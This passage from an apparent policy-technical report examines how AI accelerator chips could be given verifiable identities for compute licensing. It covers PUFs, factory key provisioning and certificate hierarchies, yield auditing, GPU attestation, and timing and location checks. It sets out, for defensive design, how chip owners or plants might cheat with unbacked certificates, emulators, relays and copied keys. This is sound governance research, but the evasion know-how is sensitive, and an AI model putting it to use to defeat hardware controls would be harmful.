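A PUF can also be built into the casing around a chip, so that opening the casing to reach the circuits destroys the key. An early version described by Rührmair and Holcomb was a protective coating whose electrical capacitance varied from place to place. The chip measured the capacitance with built-in sensors and derived a key from it.

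Vincent Immler, who co-wrote the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues, has worked with others on covers that protect a whole circuit board. Each cover contains a fine mesh of electrodes, and the capacitance between them varies slightly from one cover to the next. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures the capacitance and uses it to derive a key that decrypts the device's other secrets. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitance, so the circuit can no longer rebuild the key.

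Conventional tamper-detecting enclosures need a battery because their sensors must be running during an attack to erase the secrets. An enclosure PUF doesn't need a battery, because if the owner drills a hole while the device is unpowered in a warehouse, the damage is still there at the next start.

Error correction is difficult because it has to correct for changes in the cover caused by heat and ageing, but not for those caused by a small hole. Honest owners lose their keys if it corrects too little, and an attacker can get a thin probe through if it corrects too much. AI hardware makes this harder because the cover would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat and leave room for power and data connections.

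Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and enforces rules on it, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. An enclosure PUF would be less destructive, because a chip with a damaged casing would lose its identity but might still be repairable. No enclosure protects against faulty firmware that leaks the key or an owner who infers it from the chip's power draw, because neither requires opening the enclosure.

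### PUFs in AI chips

The measurements above come from small microcontrollers, some with 90-nanometer circuits. Much of the recent work, including the 2025 and 2026 studies of error rates, still uses such devices. AI chips have much finer circuits and run hotter, so their noise and bias could be quite different. There is little public evidence on PUFs in AI accelerators, memory stacks or advanced chip packages.

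Petrie's 2025 off-switch design is one of the few proposals for controlling AI chips that mention physical unclonable functions (PUFs). In the variant without cryptography, each security block shares thousands of secret bits with the authorizer, and Petrie notes that a PUF could supply them instead of antifuses. The authorizer would then need a record of every block's response. Petrie also suggests putting security blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layer at the base of a high-bandwidth memory stack, which sits next to the processor in an AI chip's package. A PUF there would also be hard to probe, but it would identify the memory stack, so the manufacturer would have to tie the stack securely to the processor.

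### PUFs compared with fuses

The main advantage of a PUF is that the key does not exist while the power is off. Fuses hold their contents permanently, so an attacker can take an unpowered chip apart at leisure, and specialists have already read antifuses in an older type of chip. An unpowered SRAM PUF contains only helper data and the tiny differences between its transistors, so an attacker generally has to extract the key from a running chip, which is harder.

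However, the owner of an AI chip can switch it on at any time. The startup pattern and the key then exist, at least briefly, in ordinary digital form, and Rührmair and Holcomb report that researchers have read the cells of a powered SRAM PUF. An attacker can also target the calculation that rebuilds the key. *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors* (2020) points out that enrollment happens once, but reconstruction happens many times over a product's life. Each reconstruction gives an attacker another chance to measure the chip's power use for traces of the secret.

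| | Root secret in fuses | SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Power off | The secret stays in the fuses | No stored key, only helper data |
| Power on | The chip handles the secret | The chip handles the startup pattern and the secret |
| Reliability | The same value at every start | Depends on error correction, temperature and age |
| Main source of weak keys | A poor random number generator | Biased cells |
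| Permanent storage needed | The secret | Helper data, often longer than the secret |
| Certification by the manufacturer | Needed | Needed |

A chip with a PUF could replace a leaked key by enrolling again with a new random key and new helper data, whereas nobody can rewrite a secret in fuses. But enrolling again helps only if the thief got no more than a key that the chip had derived from the enrolled key with a one-way function such as a hash. A thief who has the old enrolled key and the old helper data can compute the startup pattern, because *h* = *w* ⊕ *c*. In the example with seven cells, 1001011 ⊕ 1111111 gives 0110100, the original reading. With the pattern and the new helper data, the thief can compute the new key as well.

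Manufacturers can combine the two methods, as in the Synopsys product that uses a PUF key to encrypt the contents of antifuses. An attacker then has to obtain both the stored data and the startup pattern.

With either method, the manufacturer has to certify each chip's public key while the chip is in trusted hands. If the manufacturer also keeps each chip's startup pattern from enrollment, that archive would be as valuable to a thief as a database of injected secrets.

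## Certifying keys through the supply chain

Whoever signs a device certificate needs evidence that the private key exists only inside a real chip, and the public key alone cannot provide that evidence. The best place to get it is the factory, before the future owner has access to the chip.

### From wafer to data center

Several companies handle an AI chip before its owner does. The table follows a chip that generates its own root secret. AI chip makers publish little about this process, so the steps in the table combine Caliptra's life-cycle states with Google's description of its own security chips.

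| Station | Who has access | Root secret | Public key and certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | The foundry or a test company, with wide debug access | None yet | None yet |
| Packaging | The packaging plant | None yet | None yet |
| Final test and provisioning | The packaging or test plant | The chip generates it and burns it into fuses | A test machine reads out the public key, and the manufacturer's certificate authority signs the certificate |
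| Board assembly | A contract manufacturer | Locked in the chip | The assembler has the chip sign a nonce and checks the result against the certificate |
| Data center | The owner | Locked in the chip, unless the owner extracts it | The authorizer registers the chip |

At wafer test, the chips (called dies at this stage) are still joined on a disk of silicon. This is too early to give them secrets, because debug access is wide open and many of the dies will fail later. Waiting until board assembly would give one more company a chance to swap a chip for another before the secret is installed.

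A chip should receive its certificate only after it passes its final test. A chip whose computing circuits don't work may still have a working security processor. If that chip had a certificate, it could respond to the authorizer as if it were a working accelerator.

The H100 seems to follow a different sequence. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that Nvidia keeps the public half of each chip's fused identity key and destroys all copies of the private half during manufacture. This suggests that Nvidia injects the key from outside, because a key generated on the chip would normally have no copies to destroy. An authorizer would then have to trust that Nvidia destroyed every copy.

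### Google's provisioning room

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* gives a much fuller account. Titan is a small security chip that checks the firmware of Google's servers. Google provisions it in a secure room at the packaging and test plant, with four cameras and a door that should open only in an operational emergency. Nobody is in the room while the machines work:

1. A new chip enters through the wall, and an automated handler connects it to a "Scribe", another Titan chip sealed in epoxy with tamper-evident markings.
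2. The Scribe sends the new chip its provisioning firmware. The chip checks the firmware against a public key in its permanent memory.
3. The chip generates a random secret and burns it into its fuses. The Scribe never learns the secret.
4. The chip sends out a record containing its public key, authenticated with a "class key" that is part of the chip's design.
5. The Scribe signs the record with its own key and uploads it to a Google database.

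A stolen Scribe would be of little use to a thief because it holds its signing key only in volatile memory and has to fetch an encrypted copy from Google every time it starts. Google also requires several administrators to act together before its certificate authority issues anything. According to Google Cloud, they check each chip's request against the factory database.

As another precaution, Google's Titan chips start with no features enabled, which makes a stolen wafer less attractive. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reported this from a Google talk.

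Google has a strong incentive to run this process honestly because it puts the chips in its own servers. But a manufacturer of licensed AI chips would certify them for customers who might pay for a false certificate. The state where the plant is might also be one of the parties the licenses are meant to restrain.

### The general standard: IEEE 802.1AR

Manufacturers of network equipment have long needed to give devices an identity at the factory. The engineering association IEEE (2018) published the standard for this, 802.1AR, which defines an initial device identity, or IDevID, a term Caliptra also uses. An IDevID consists of a private key, a certificate that links the matching public key to a name for the device, and a chain of certificates leading to a root that verifiers trust. The supplier creates the IDevID before delivery, and the buyer can add local identities (LDevIDs) later.

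The standard recommends, but does not require, that devices generate their own private keys. In one of its examples, a station connects to identical devices one at a time and gives each its private key and certificate. The manufacturer can sign the certificates itself or use an outside authority. IEEE adds that conforming to the standard does not ensure that a device is secure.

The disclosure rules are more useful to an authorizer. A supplier must publish how its certificate authority issues certificates. It must also disclose how it generates and installs private keys and what it will do if one is compromised. An authorizer could refuse to license a manufacturer's chips until it has seen these documents and sent someone to check them.

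### Nvidia's certificate hierarchy

Nvidia certifies its products through Nvidia Device Identity Services (NDIS). It provides certificates and certificate policies on the service's public website. Customers can also query the status of a device certificate, as Nvidia's *API Documentation* explains.

Most of the detailed documents cover network and switch equipment. The clearest account of who signs what is for the GB200 NVL switch tray, a unit that connects the AI chips in a rack. Nvidia puts the tray's identity key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard type of security chip, and describes three levels of authority above it. The documents for the ConnectX-8 network card (Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*) and the BlueField-3 data processing unit describe two further levels below the device certificate. For a newer tray, the VR NVL, Nvidia's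 *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* names the authorities themselves:

| Level | GB200 NVL switch tray | ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 | VR NVL switch tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity root authority, which signs its own certificate | Supplied in the device's firmware image | Platform Identity CA |
| 2 | Authority for TPM identities, kept at headquarters | Supplied in the firmware image | Switch Tray Identity |
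| 3 | Authorities for the provisioning facilities | Supplied in the firmware image | Four issuing authorities, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17 |
| 4 | The TPM's attestation key | Device certificate, added during manufacture and write-protected | Individual trays |
| 5 | – | Certificate with a hash of the hardware configuration and first updatable firmware | – |
| 6 | – | Certificate with a hash of the main firmware; its key signs measurements | – |

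The factory adds the level 4 certificate to each network device. The device creates its level 5 and 6 certificates each time it starts, and these serve the same purpose as the DICE keys that depend on a chip's firmware.

Giving each provisioning facility its own certificate authority limits the damage from a theft. If someone steals one facility's signing key, certificates from the other facilities remain valid. But a thief with the root key could create new authorities.

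Nertney describes the H100 in less detail. Its device certificate chains to Nvidia's root through one or more intermediate authorities. A user can get the certificate from the chip or look it up in Nvidia's identity service with an identifier embedded in the chip. The H100 may well have an authority at each facility too, but the switch documents don't prove it.

### Chips made outside the count

A plant that has the masks for a chip can make more chips than its customer ordered and sell the extras privately. Chip designers worried about this long before anyone proposed compute licenses, because many of them pay other companies to make their chips.

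In 2007, Yousra Alkabani and Farinaz Koushanfar of Rice University proposed "active hardware metering", in which the designer controls how many working copies of a chip exist. Later that year, they and Miodrag Potkonjak showed how to check chips continuously and enable or disable them in use, which is similar to a compute license.

Koushanfar then worked with Jarrod Roy and Igor Markov of the University of Michigan on *EPIC* (2008), short for "Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits". In this scheme, extra circuits keep a new chip from working until it receives an unlocking key. Each chip generates its own key pair, and the factory sends the public key to the designer. The designer encrypts the unlocking key so that only that chip's private key can decrypt it. Since the factory has to request an unlocking key for each chip, the designer can count the chips.

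The scheme was meant to deter commercial pirates. Markov said in Machine Design's *Unique Locks on Microchips Could Reduce Hardware Piracy* that someone with $100 million could still take a chip apart and reverse-engineer it, but that the scheme only had to make piracy cost more than a license. A state that wants AI chips might be willing to spend that much.

Compute licensing deals with overproduced chips in much the same way. An extra chip has no device certificate, so the authorizer won't issue it a license, and it won't run without one. The authorizer doesn't need to know how many extra chips a plant has made.

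This protection works only if every chip leaves the factory with the license check switched on, including any that a dishonest plant makes on the side, and if the plant cannot choose the authorizer's public key. A plant that burns the key into fuses could burn a different one into the extra chips and sign licenses for them itself. Building the key into the circuit, as Petrie proposes for security blocks, would force a cheating plant to alter the masks.

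### Certificates without chips

An unbacked certificate is a valid device certificate for a private key that is not confined to a genuine chip. A corrupt employee could generate a thousand key pairs on a laptop and slip the public keys into the day's batch for signing. The employee could also keep copies of keys that the factory injects into real chips.

Selling unbacked certificates is a worse fraud than overproducing chips. The buyer of an unbacked certificate can use it to give an emulator an identity without opening a chip, while the buyer of an extra chip still has to get around the license check. Certificates are also easier to smuggle, since a thousand of them fit on a memory stick.

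The EPIC scheme had a version of this problem. In *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Koontz (2008) objected that the scheme seemed to assume the pirate had no part in design, manufacturing or testing. A dishonest factory could generate a key pair on a laptop, send the designer the public key, and use the private key to decrypt the reply.

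Some unbacked certificates name a chip that does not exist, but others could reuse the name of a genuine chip. Under 802.1AR, two certificates from the same authority with the same device name identify the same device, even if their serial numbers differ. An authorizer that followed this rule without also checking the public key would accept an emulator's reports as the genuine chip's. It should therefore record one public key for each device ID and investigate if a second key appears.

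The greatest risk is that an attacker gains control of a certified authority and can then sign any number of device certificates. IEEE warns that someone could trick or coerce a genuine authority into certifying one that the attacker controls. To prevent this, the authorizer can accept certificates only from a fixed list of authorities and require public notice before anyone adds to the list.

### What yield can hide

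The obvious check is to compare the number of certificates with the number of working chips, but outsiders do not know exactly what share of a plant's dies work. This share, called the yield, is always below 100%.

Suppose a manufacturer orders 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each. With a yield of 80% after all tests, the plant produces

10,000 × 60 × 0.80 = 480,000 working chips

and 120,000 rejects. Each percentage point of yield represents 6,000 chips. An auditor who can estimate the yield only to within two points either way would accept any total from 468,000 to 492,000.

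| | Working chips | Rejects | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 480,000 | 120,000 | 80.0% |
| Reported by a plant that hides 6,000 chips | 474,000 | 126,000 | 79.0% |
| Reported by a plant that signs 1,000 unbacked certificates | 481,000 | 119,000 | 80.2% |

A plant that secretly makes extra chips reports a lower yield than it achieved to explain the missing chips, while a plant that signs certificates for chips that don't exist reports a higher one. The second fraud is much harder to detect from the totals, because a thousand emulator identities change the yield by only a sixth of a percentage point.

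Chance does not explain the auditor's uncertainty. If every die had an independent 80% chance of working, the total would typically vary by only about 310 chips:

√(600,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 310

Underreported yield is hard to detect because the true yield changes as engineers adjust the process, and the plant itself supplies the test results. Counts from individual wafers are even less informative. On a wafer with 48 working dies, chance alone accounts for a variation of about three, so a plant could report 47 and keep one, collecting 10,000 chips over 10,000 wafers.

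Counting individual dies works better than comparing totals. The plant gives each die an ID based on its wafer number and position, and records what became of it: certified, rejected, or kept for engineering. Auditors can then ask to see the rejects. In the example, 6,000 of the 126,000 reported rejects have left the building as working chips. If an auditor picks 100 at random, the chance that the plant can produce all of them is

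(1 − 6,000 ÷ 126,000)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.8%

Checking rejects would not expose a plant that ran extra wafers off the books, and 125 extra wafers would be enough to make 6,000 working chips. Auditors would have to look for evidence of the extra wafers in the plant's wafer purchases or in other companies' records. If each chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, for instance, 6,000 extra chips require 36,000 stacks that some memory maker has sold.

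### Keeping unbacked certificates out

A manufacturer can limit how many certificates a plant can sign. The signing key sits in a hardware security module that stops signing after a set number of certificates until headquarters authorizes more. For a lot of 100 wafers, which should produce about 4,800 chips, headquarters might allow 4,900 signatures and cancel any left over. But a plant that misused the 100 spare signatures in each of 100 lots would have 10,000 certificates that match no real chip. Headquarters can avoid allowing spare signatures by waiting for the final test results and authorizing exactly one per working chip, though falsified results could still give the plant extra signatures.

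Requiring signatures from two organizations would prevent a corrupt one from certifying a fake key alone. The test machine could sign a statement that it read a public key from a particular die, and headquarters could certify that key only if the die is on the list of working chips. Google uses a similar arrangement for Titan, but it controls both steps. For licensed chips, the second signer should be independent of the manufacturer, and ideally outside the reach of the government most likely to pressure it.

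The TPM in the GB200 switch tray has a separate endorsement key that the TPM's manufacturer has certified. A provisioning station could use this key to confirm that the TPM is genuine before certifying its attestation key. If the station makes this check, someone who wanted an unbacked certificate would have to deceive two companies. AI chips that generate their keys internally have no earlier certificate for the station to check.

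**Public logs.** The manufacturer could also be required to enter every certificate in a public, append-only log, which anyone can read and nobody can secretly change. Web browsers already use such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing or deleting any entry changes this final hash, which the operator publishes regularly. A chip can prove that its certificate is in a log of 480,000 by supplying 19 hashes, or 608 bytes at 32 bytes each.

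If the authorizer accepts only logged certificates, a corrupt employee has to publish an unbacked certificate to use it. The log gives everyone the same total to compare with the number of chips tested, packaged and shipped, although it does not show which entries are unbacked. It also makes a second certificate for the same device ID easy to find. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so the authorizer and outside monitors need to compare the published hashes. Manufacturers may object that the log would reveal their sales figures.

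An inspector can find unbacked certificates directly by picking entries from the log and asking to see the chips. Each chip has to sign a new nonce while directly connected to the inspector's equipment. With 1,000 unbacked certificates among 480,000, a sample of 1,500 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. With only ten, the chance falls to about 3%, so sampling can rule out large frauds but not small ones. Inspectors should do this before the chips leave the plant, because afterwards they would have to find them in data centers all over the world.

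Letting auditors into the process has a precedent. Apple commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process some AI requests from its devices. The latest report, Apple (2026), covers the year to the end of April 2026 and assesses security, processing integrity and confidentiality. Such a report can show that a company followed its own procedures. An authorizer would also want to choose the auditors itself and have them count dies and test chips.

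### Repair, resale and scrap

Since the certificate belongs to the chip, replacing a fan or a power circuit on the board does not affect it, but repairs inside the chip's package can make attestation fail. Nvidia's H100 family can repair a failing memory channel, which changes the measurements the chip reports, and drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognize the change. Nvidia says such failures are not a security problem. An authorizer would need to know about such changes in advance, or it would cut off honest owners whose chips had just been repaired.

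If the chip itself fails and the manufacturer sends a replacement, the new chip has its own identity. The authorizer should ask the manufacturer to confirm that it has received the old one. Otherwise, an owner could report a working chip as broken and get an extra one.

A chip keeps the same key when it is resold. If the authorizer keeps a registry, the buyer and seller should both report the sale, and the chip should sign a nonce at its new location. A draft specification by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open designs for data center hardware, suggests a stronger approach, in which buyers would issue their own certificate for each device when it arrives. They would rely on the manufacturer's certificate authority only at that moment, so someone who stole the authority's signing key a year later could not use it to add false devices to the buyers' lists.

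An authorizer could do the same when a chip is first delivered or changes hands. It would have to send an inspector, because an emulator with an unbacked certificate could apply for a second certificate online. According to the draft, the usual request for a new certificate is signed only by the key in question, so nothing shows which device sent it. The draft adds a nonce and a signature from a key that is already certified on the device. Some hardware would rule this approach out. The external security chips that Nvidia uses for attestation accept only certificates that lead back to Nvidia's own root, although the ConnectX-8 card has room for customers' certificates.

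A board scrapped for a burnt-out power supply may still hold a working chip. A chip that follows Caliptra's design can erase its own secrets before disposal, but it then has no key to sign a statement saying so. The authorizer can't remotely distinguish it from a chip that someone has unplugged and hidden, so it should keep the chip in its inventory until an inspector or trusted recycler has seen it destroyed. Plants should also have the destruction of their rejected chips witnessed, especially any that already have keys.

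### Chips already sold

A manufacturer cannot provision chips that are already in their owners' buildings. Nertney traces Nvidia's protections over four generations. The V100 checked its firmware, the T4 encrypted it, and the Ampere generation added a separate controller on the board to verify it. The H100, from the next generation, is the first chip that Nertney describes as fully capable of confidential computing.

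A firmware update could have an older chip generate a key, but without protected storage the owner could read it. The separate controller on an Ampere board could hold a key, but that key would identify the board, and an owner could move the AI chip to another one. Inspectors could seal the chip to the board, but they would have to visit every data center. For many older chips, it may be more practical to record who owns them and wait for them to become obsolete.

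The H100 has a key and a certificate, but Nvidia issued them without a public log. If unbacked certificates already exist, a later audit is unlikely to find them all. Nvidia could at least stop their number from growing by publishing the hash of its complete list of H100 public keys once it stops making the chip. Authorizers could then reject any H100 key not on the list. Nvidia has kept the public keys, and at 96 bytes each, a million would take up less than 100 megabytes.

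## Telling a genuine accelerator from an emulator or a relay

An authorizer with a list of genuine public keys knows which keys to accept, but not which devices are using them. The answer to a challenge could come from the right accelerator, a laptop with a copied key, or a genuine chip in another country.

A laptop has no computing power worth unlocking, so an owner who passes one off as an accelerator profits only from what the authorizer wrongly believes:

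- **Licenses for other chips.** If licenses are tied only to nonces, an emulator with an accepted key can submit a smuggled chip's nonce as its own, and the smuggled chip can then use the license. This fails if each license also names a device ID that the owner cannot change.
- **A false report of light use.** Suppose an owner has disabled the circuit that halts chip 12 but not its meter. The chip's own report would give the owner away, so an emulator reports an idle week instead.
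- **A chip that seems to be present.** A company that has declared 1,000 chips and sold 300 of them to a barred buyer can have 300 emulators answer for the missing ones.

An emulator needs a key that the authorizer accepts, either one copied from a real chip or one whose certificate doesn't correspond to any real chip. A relay has a genuine chip elsewhere do the signing, so it doesn't need a stolen key.

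Fake accelerators have also been a problem in ordinary commerce. io.net is an online marketplace where people rent out graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes). In 2024, it was flooded with fake GPUs, which people claimed to have but didn't. Customers who rent a missing GPU soon find out because their jobs don't run. An authorizer doesn't run jobs on the chips it licenses, so it needs another way to detect fakes.

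### How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

Nvidia's data center GPUs can already answer challenges. Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that come out at the end. The verifier is normally a program on the customer's server or an online service run by Nvidia. In a licensing scheme, the authorizer would want to do the checking itself:

1. The verifier picks a 32-byte nonce.
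2. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its device identity key, and the driver on the server supplies three more, up to Nvidia's root. A dishonest driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy before checking the chain.
3. It asks Nvidia's status service whether each certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The signed reply contains a nonce of its own, so nobody can resend a "good" from before a revocation.
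4. The GPU returns an attestation report with the verifier's nonce, 64 measurement records (mostly hashes of firmware and settings) and data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. It signs the report with its attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the report.
6. It downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements.
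7. It issues a result token, which states whether the GPU passed overall and on each check, and gives the GPU's model, identity and nonce.

Intel (2026) documents a service that forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia and puts Nvidia's token inside its own. Each request can cover up to eight GPUs. Its sample token is valid for five minutes, but the GPU certificates in the same sample expire on December 31, 9999, so in practice only revocation would end their use.

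Another of Intel's samples shows a failure. The second GPU has a valid certificate, the right nonce and a correct signature, but its measurements do not match the reference values. An authorizer should treat this as a genuine chip with the wrong firmware, which may need only an update. The other checks catch different problems:

| What answers the challenge | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| A program that resends last week's report | Nonce |
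| A program with a key pair it has generated itself | Certificate chain |
| A program with a real chip's certificate but not its key | Signature |
| A real chip whose certificate Nvidia has revoked | Revocation |
| A real chip with unapproved firmware | Reference values |
| A program with a copied key | None |
| A relay to a real chip | None |

A failure to answer is harder to interpret. Intel warns that its service issues no token when Nvidia's is unavailable, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. An authorizer that treated every timeout as fraud would penalize owners for outages they didn't cause.

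### What a pass proves

A pass proves that a certified key signed this nonce together with measurements that Nvidia approves. Nvidia's list of claims does not cover the GPU's location or how much work it has done.

Passing a challenge also doesn't show that the chip does the owner's computing. An owner could keep one GPU for answering challenges and run every job on ten others that never attest. For a batch of eight GPUs, the authorizer should also check that all the identities are different, because one chip can sign the same nonce eight times.

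The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people often confuse three things: protecting a program while it runs, proving which software is running, and vouching for who has physical custody of the machine. Attestation does only the second, and in licensing the party with custody is the one suspected of cheating.

### Relays and borrowed evidence

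To relay a challenge, the owner's computer passes it to a genuine chip and returns the chip's answer. This does not harm a usage report. If the authorizer asks for chip 12's report and chip 12 signs it, it does not matter how many computers carried the message. Relaying is dangerous when the authorizer draws a conclusion from where the answer arrived, or combines the answer with evidence from another machine.

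Nvidia's confidential computing mode needs a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU to manage the GPU, so Intel calls GPU-only attestation incomplete. Intel's attestation service collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU separately and then combines it.

Suppose an authorizer approves a program that runs on the CPU and logs every job sent to the GPU. The owner runs it on server A, where it has almost nothing to log, and runs unlogged jobs on chip 12 in server B. The owner then submits server A's CPU evidence with chip 12's GPU evidence. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, so the authorizer wrongly concludes that chip 12 has done almost no work. Including the same nonce in both would not expose this, because the owner can send one nonce to two servers.

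*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a similar fraud, in which an attacker obtains a genuine attestation report from a machine it controls and presents it with a certificate chain published by a trusted organization. The verifier accepts them if it does not detect that they come from different machines. The paper's defense works only if attackers cannot physically reach the organization's machines. A licensing scheme cannot rely on this, because the organization would be the chip's owner, who is also the possible attacker.

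The two halves need a link that the owner cannot fake. When the CPU's protected software opens an encrypted session with a GPU, the GPU proves it holds its identity key. The software can put a hash of the GPU's certificate and the session's opening messages into the statement the CPU signs. The authorizer then checks that the GPU in the CPU's statement is the one that sent the report. In the example, server A's software has no session with chip 12, so it cannot name that chip.

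*PRA-TLS* (2026) links two protected programs on one machine by a different method. Both programs derive the same machine-specific key. One encrypts the verifier's nonce with it, and the other decrypts the result. If someone has relayed the request to a second machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails. A CPU and a GPU do not start with a common secret, so they would have to set one up through a session before using this method.

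An abstract for an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) describes the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches in a rack as one system. Nvidia's attestation claims now include an optional list of the physical connections between a GPU and its switches, which a verifier could compare with the switches' own evidence. A GPU borrowed from another rack should list different connections.

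These links are only as reliable as the CPU's own attestation. In 2025, academic researchers reported that someone with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys and impersonate attested Nvidia GPUs. Intel (2025) responded that it already considered such physical attacks out of scope and that the new work did not change its position. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD, the other main maker of server CPUs, planned to issue mitigations, but CyberInsider wrote that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had acknowledged the findings and were reportedly evaluating mitigations. An authorizer cannot ignore such attacks, because every owner has physical access.

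### Timed computing challenges

An emulator on a laptop can sign quickly but cannot compute quickly. The authorizer could therefore set a problem that only a fast accelerator can finish in time:

1. The authorizer sends chip 12 a nonce.
2. The chip expands the nonce and its device ID into large tables of whole numbers. It multiplies the tables many times over, with each product feeding into the next, and hashes the last result.
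3. It signs the hash and the nonce and sends them back.
4. The authorizer checks the signature and the time taken, and recomputes a sample of the answers on its own accelerator.

Including the device ID prevents the owner from using one chip's answer for a thousand chips. The calculation uses whole numbers because rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic can depend on the order of the additions, and even a tiny difference would change the hash.

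Suppose an accelerator performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on this task, and a server CPU performs 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. A challenge of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations takes the accelerator 10 seconds and the CPU 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. With a limit of 15 seconds, an owner without an accelerator would need at least 134 such CPUs working together perfectly to answer for one chip. A daily challenge would take up about 0.01% of each chip's time for an honest owner.

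Checking also takes little compute. The authorizer can recompute 50 of 1,000 answers on its own accelerator in a little over eight minutes. If 300 of the 1,000 were made up, the chance that all 50 in the sample were good would be less than one in ten million.

So the speed test excludes software emulators but not a clone that uses a real accelerator. An owner who has copied chip 12's key can compute the answer on any fast accelerator, including a smuggled one, and sign it on a laptop. The authorizer learns that an accelerator was available for ten seconds, but not that it was chip 12. If the challenges arrived one after another, a single accelerator could answer for 8,640 chips a day.

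Challenging every chip at once makes this harder. Suppose the company that sold 300 of its 1,000 chips has kept copies of their keys. The 700 remaining chips must do the work of 1,000. If the owner can share out the work evenly, this takes them

10 × 1,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 14.3 seconds

which is still within the limit. The time depends on how many chips are missing:

| Missing chips out of 1,000 | Time for the others to answer every challenge |
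|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 seconds |
| 90 | 11.0 seconds |
| 300 | 14.3 seconds |
| 500 | 20.0 seconds |

Under a 15-second limit, a third of the chips could be missing. An 11-second limit would reduce this to about 9%, but genuine chips slowed by heat or a power cap might then fail. Problems that can't be split between chips would work better, because if a chip were missing, another would have to solve two problems and take 20 seconds. Such problems are difficult to design, since data centers connect their accelerators with very fast links so that they can share work. The owner could also rent accelerators elsewhere during the test.

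Network delays add a little uncertainty to the timing. SAGE, a 2023 research system that Gu and colleagues mention, avoids these delays by placing the verifier in a protected area of the server's CPU, but the owner physically possesses that CPU too.

### Recognizing a chip by its timing

Finer measurements might distinguish one accelerator from another. A GPU contains many processing units, and each takes a slightly different time to reach a given part of the memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) turns these delays into a fingerprint for customers who rent GPUs and want to check that they got the right one. The method needs no key from the manufacturer.

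The pattern hardly changed on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, during six hours at full load. A processing unit typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles. A simple classifier matched all 358 measurements to the correct one of two chips. However, the two chips were different models, so the test does not show that the method can distinguish two H100s. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work for that claim.

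Their measurements also show the type of chip. The H200's 132 active units fall into two groups of 66, and reaching memory on the other side takes 31 extra cycles. The B200 has two dies with 74 active units each, and reaching memory on the other die takes 30 extra cycles. The older V100 shows no such division, so an owner who ran the test on a V100 and claimed it was a B200 would produce a visibly wrong pattern.

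Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint defeats relays because a stand-in chip does not reproduce the enrolled chip's pattern. That may hold if the stand-in runs the test honestly, but the verifier receives the pattern as a set of numbers. An owner who has measured chip 12 once could have an emulator return the same numbers with a little noise added. Alpay and Alpay concede that their guarantee is not tamper-proof, and they describe the checks as suited to cooperative hosts, which excludes owners who try to cheat, the main concern here.

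### Limits on response time

A limit on response time can expose a relay to a distant chip. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the challenge, the device that answered is at most

*r* = ½ × *t* × 200 = 100*t* kilometers away

Suppose the authorizer has a server in Kuala Lumpur and expects a chip within 500 kilometers, so it allows 5 milliseconds for a challenge to reach the chip and the reply to return. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds, and the owner can't shorten it by changing the network.

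The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 20 to 25 milliseconds, the authorizer must allow for 25, and a chip that signs in 20 could be 500 kilometers farther away than allowed. A fast computer with a copied key might sign almost instantly, so it could be nearly 2,500 kilometers farther away than allowed. In any case, an owner with a copied key can keep it on a laptop in the approved building.

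Alpay and Alpay's results show that locating a machine precisely depends on having measuring points nearby. In their first test, 30 points gave a region so large that it included Reykjavik, although the machine was said to be in Sofia. They then used 169 points to locate a B200, discarded one that reported a physically impossible time, and placed the machine within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center. The closest point measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 kilometers from that point. For a V100 with no measuring point so close, the result was 270 kilometers.

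These network measurements reached the server, not the GPU inside it. A timed reply can locate the GPU only if it contains something that no other device can produce. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated this with H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests the cost could be lower.

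A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can always add delay and an ordinary network sometimes does. The authorizer can treat a fast reply as evidence that the key is nearby, but after repeated slow replies it can only refuse to renew the license or send someone to inspect the site. It also can't use response times to distinguish two machines in the same building, because 100 meters of cable adds only a millionth of a second to the round trip.

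### Tying the key to the computing circuits

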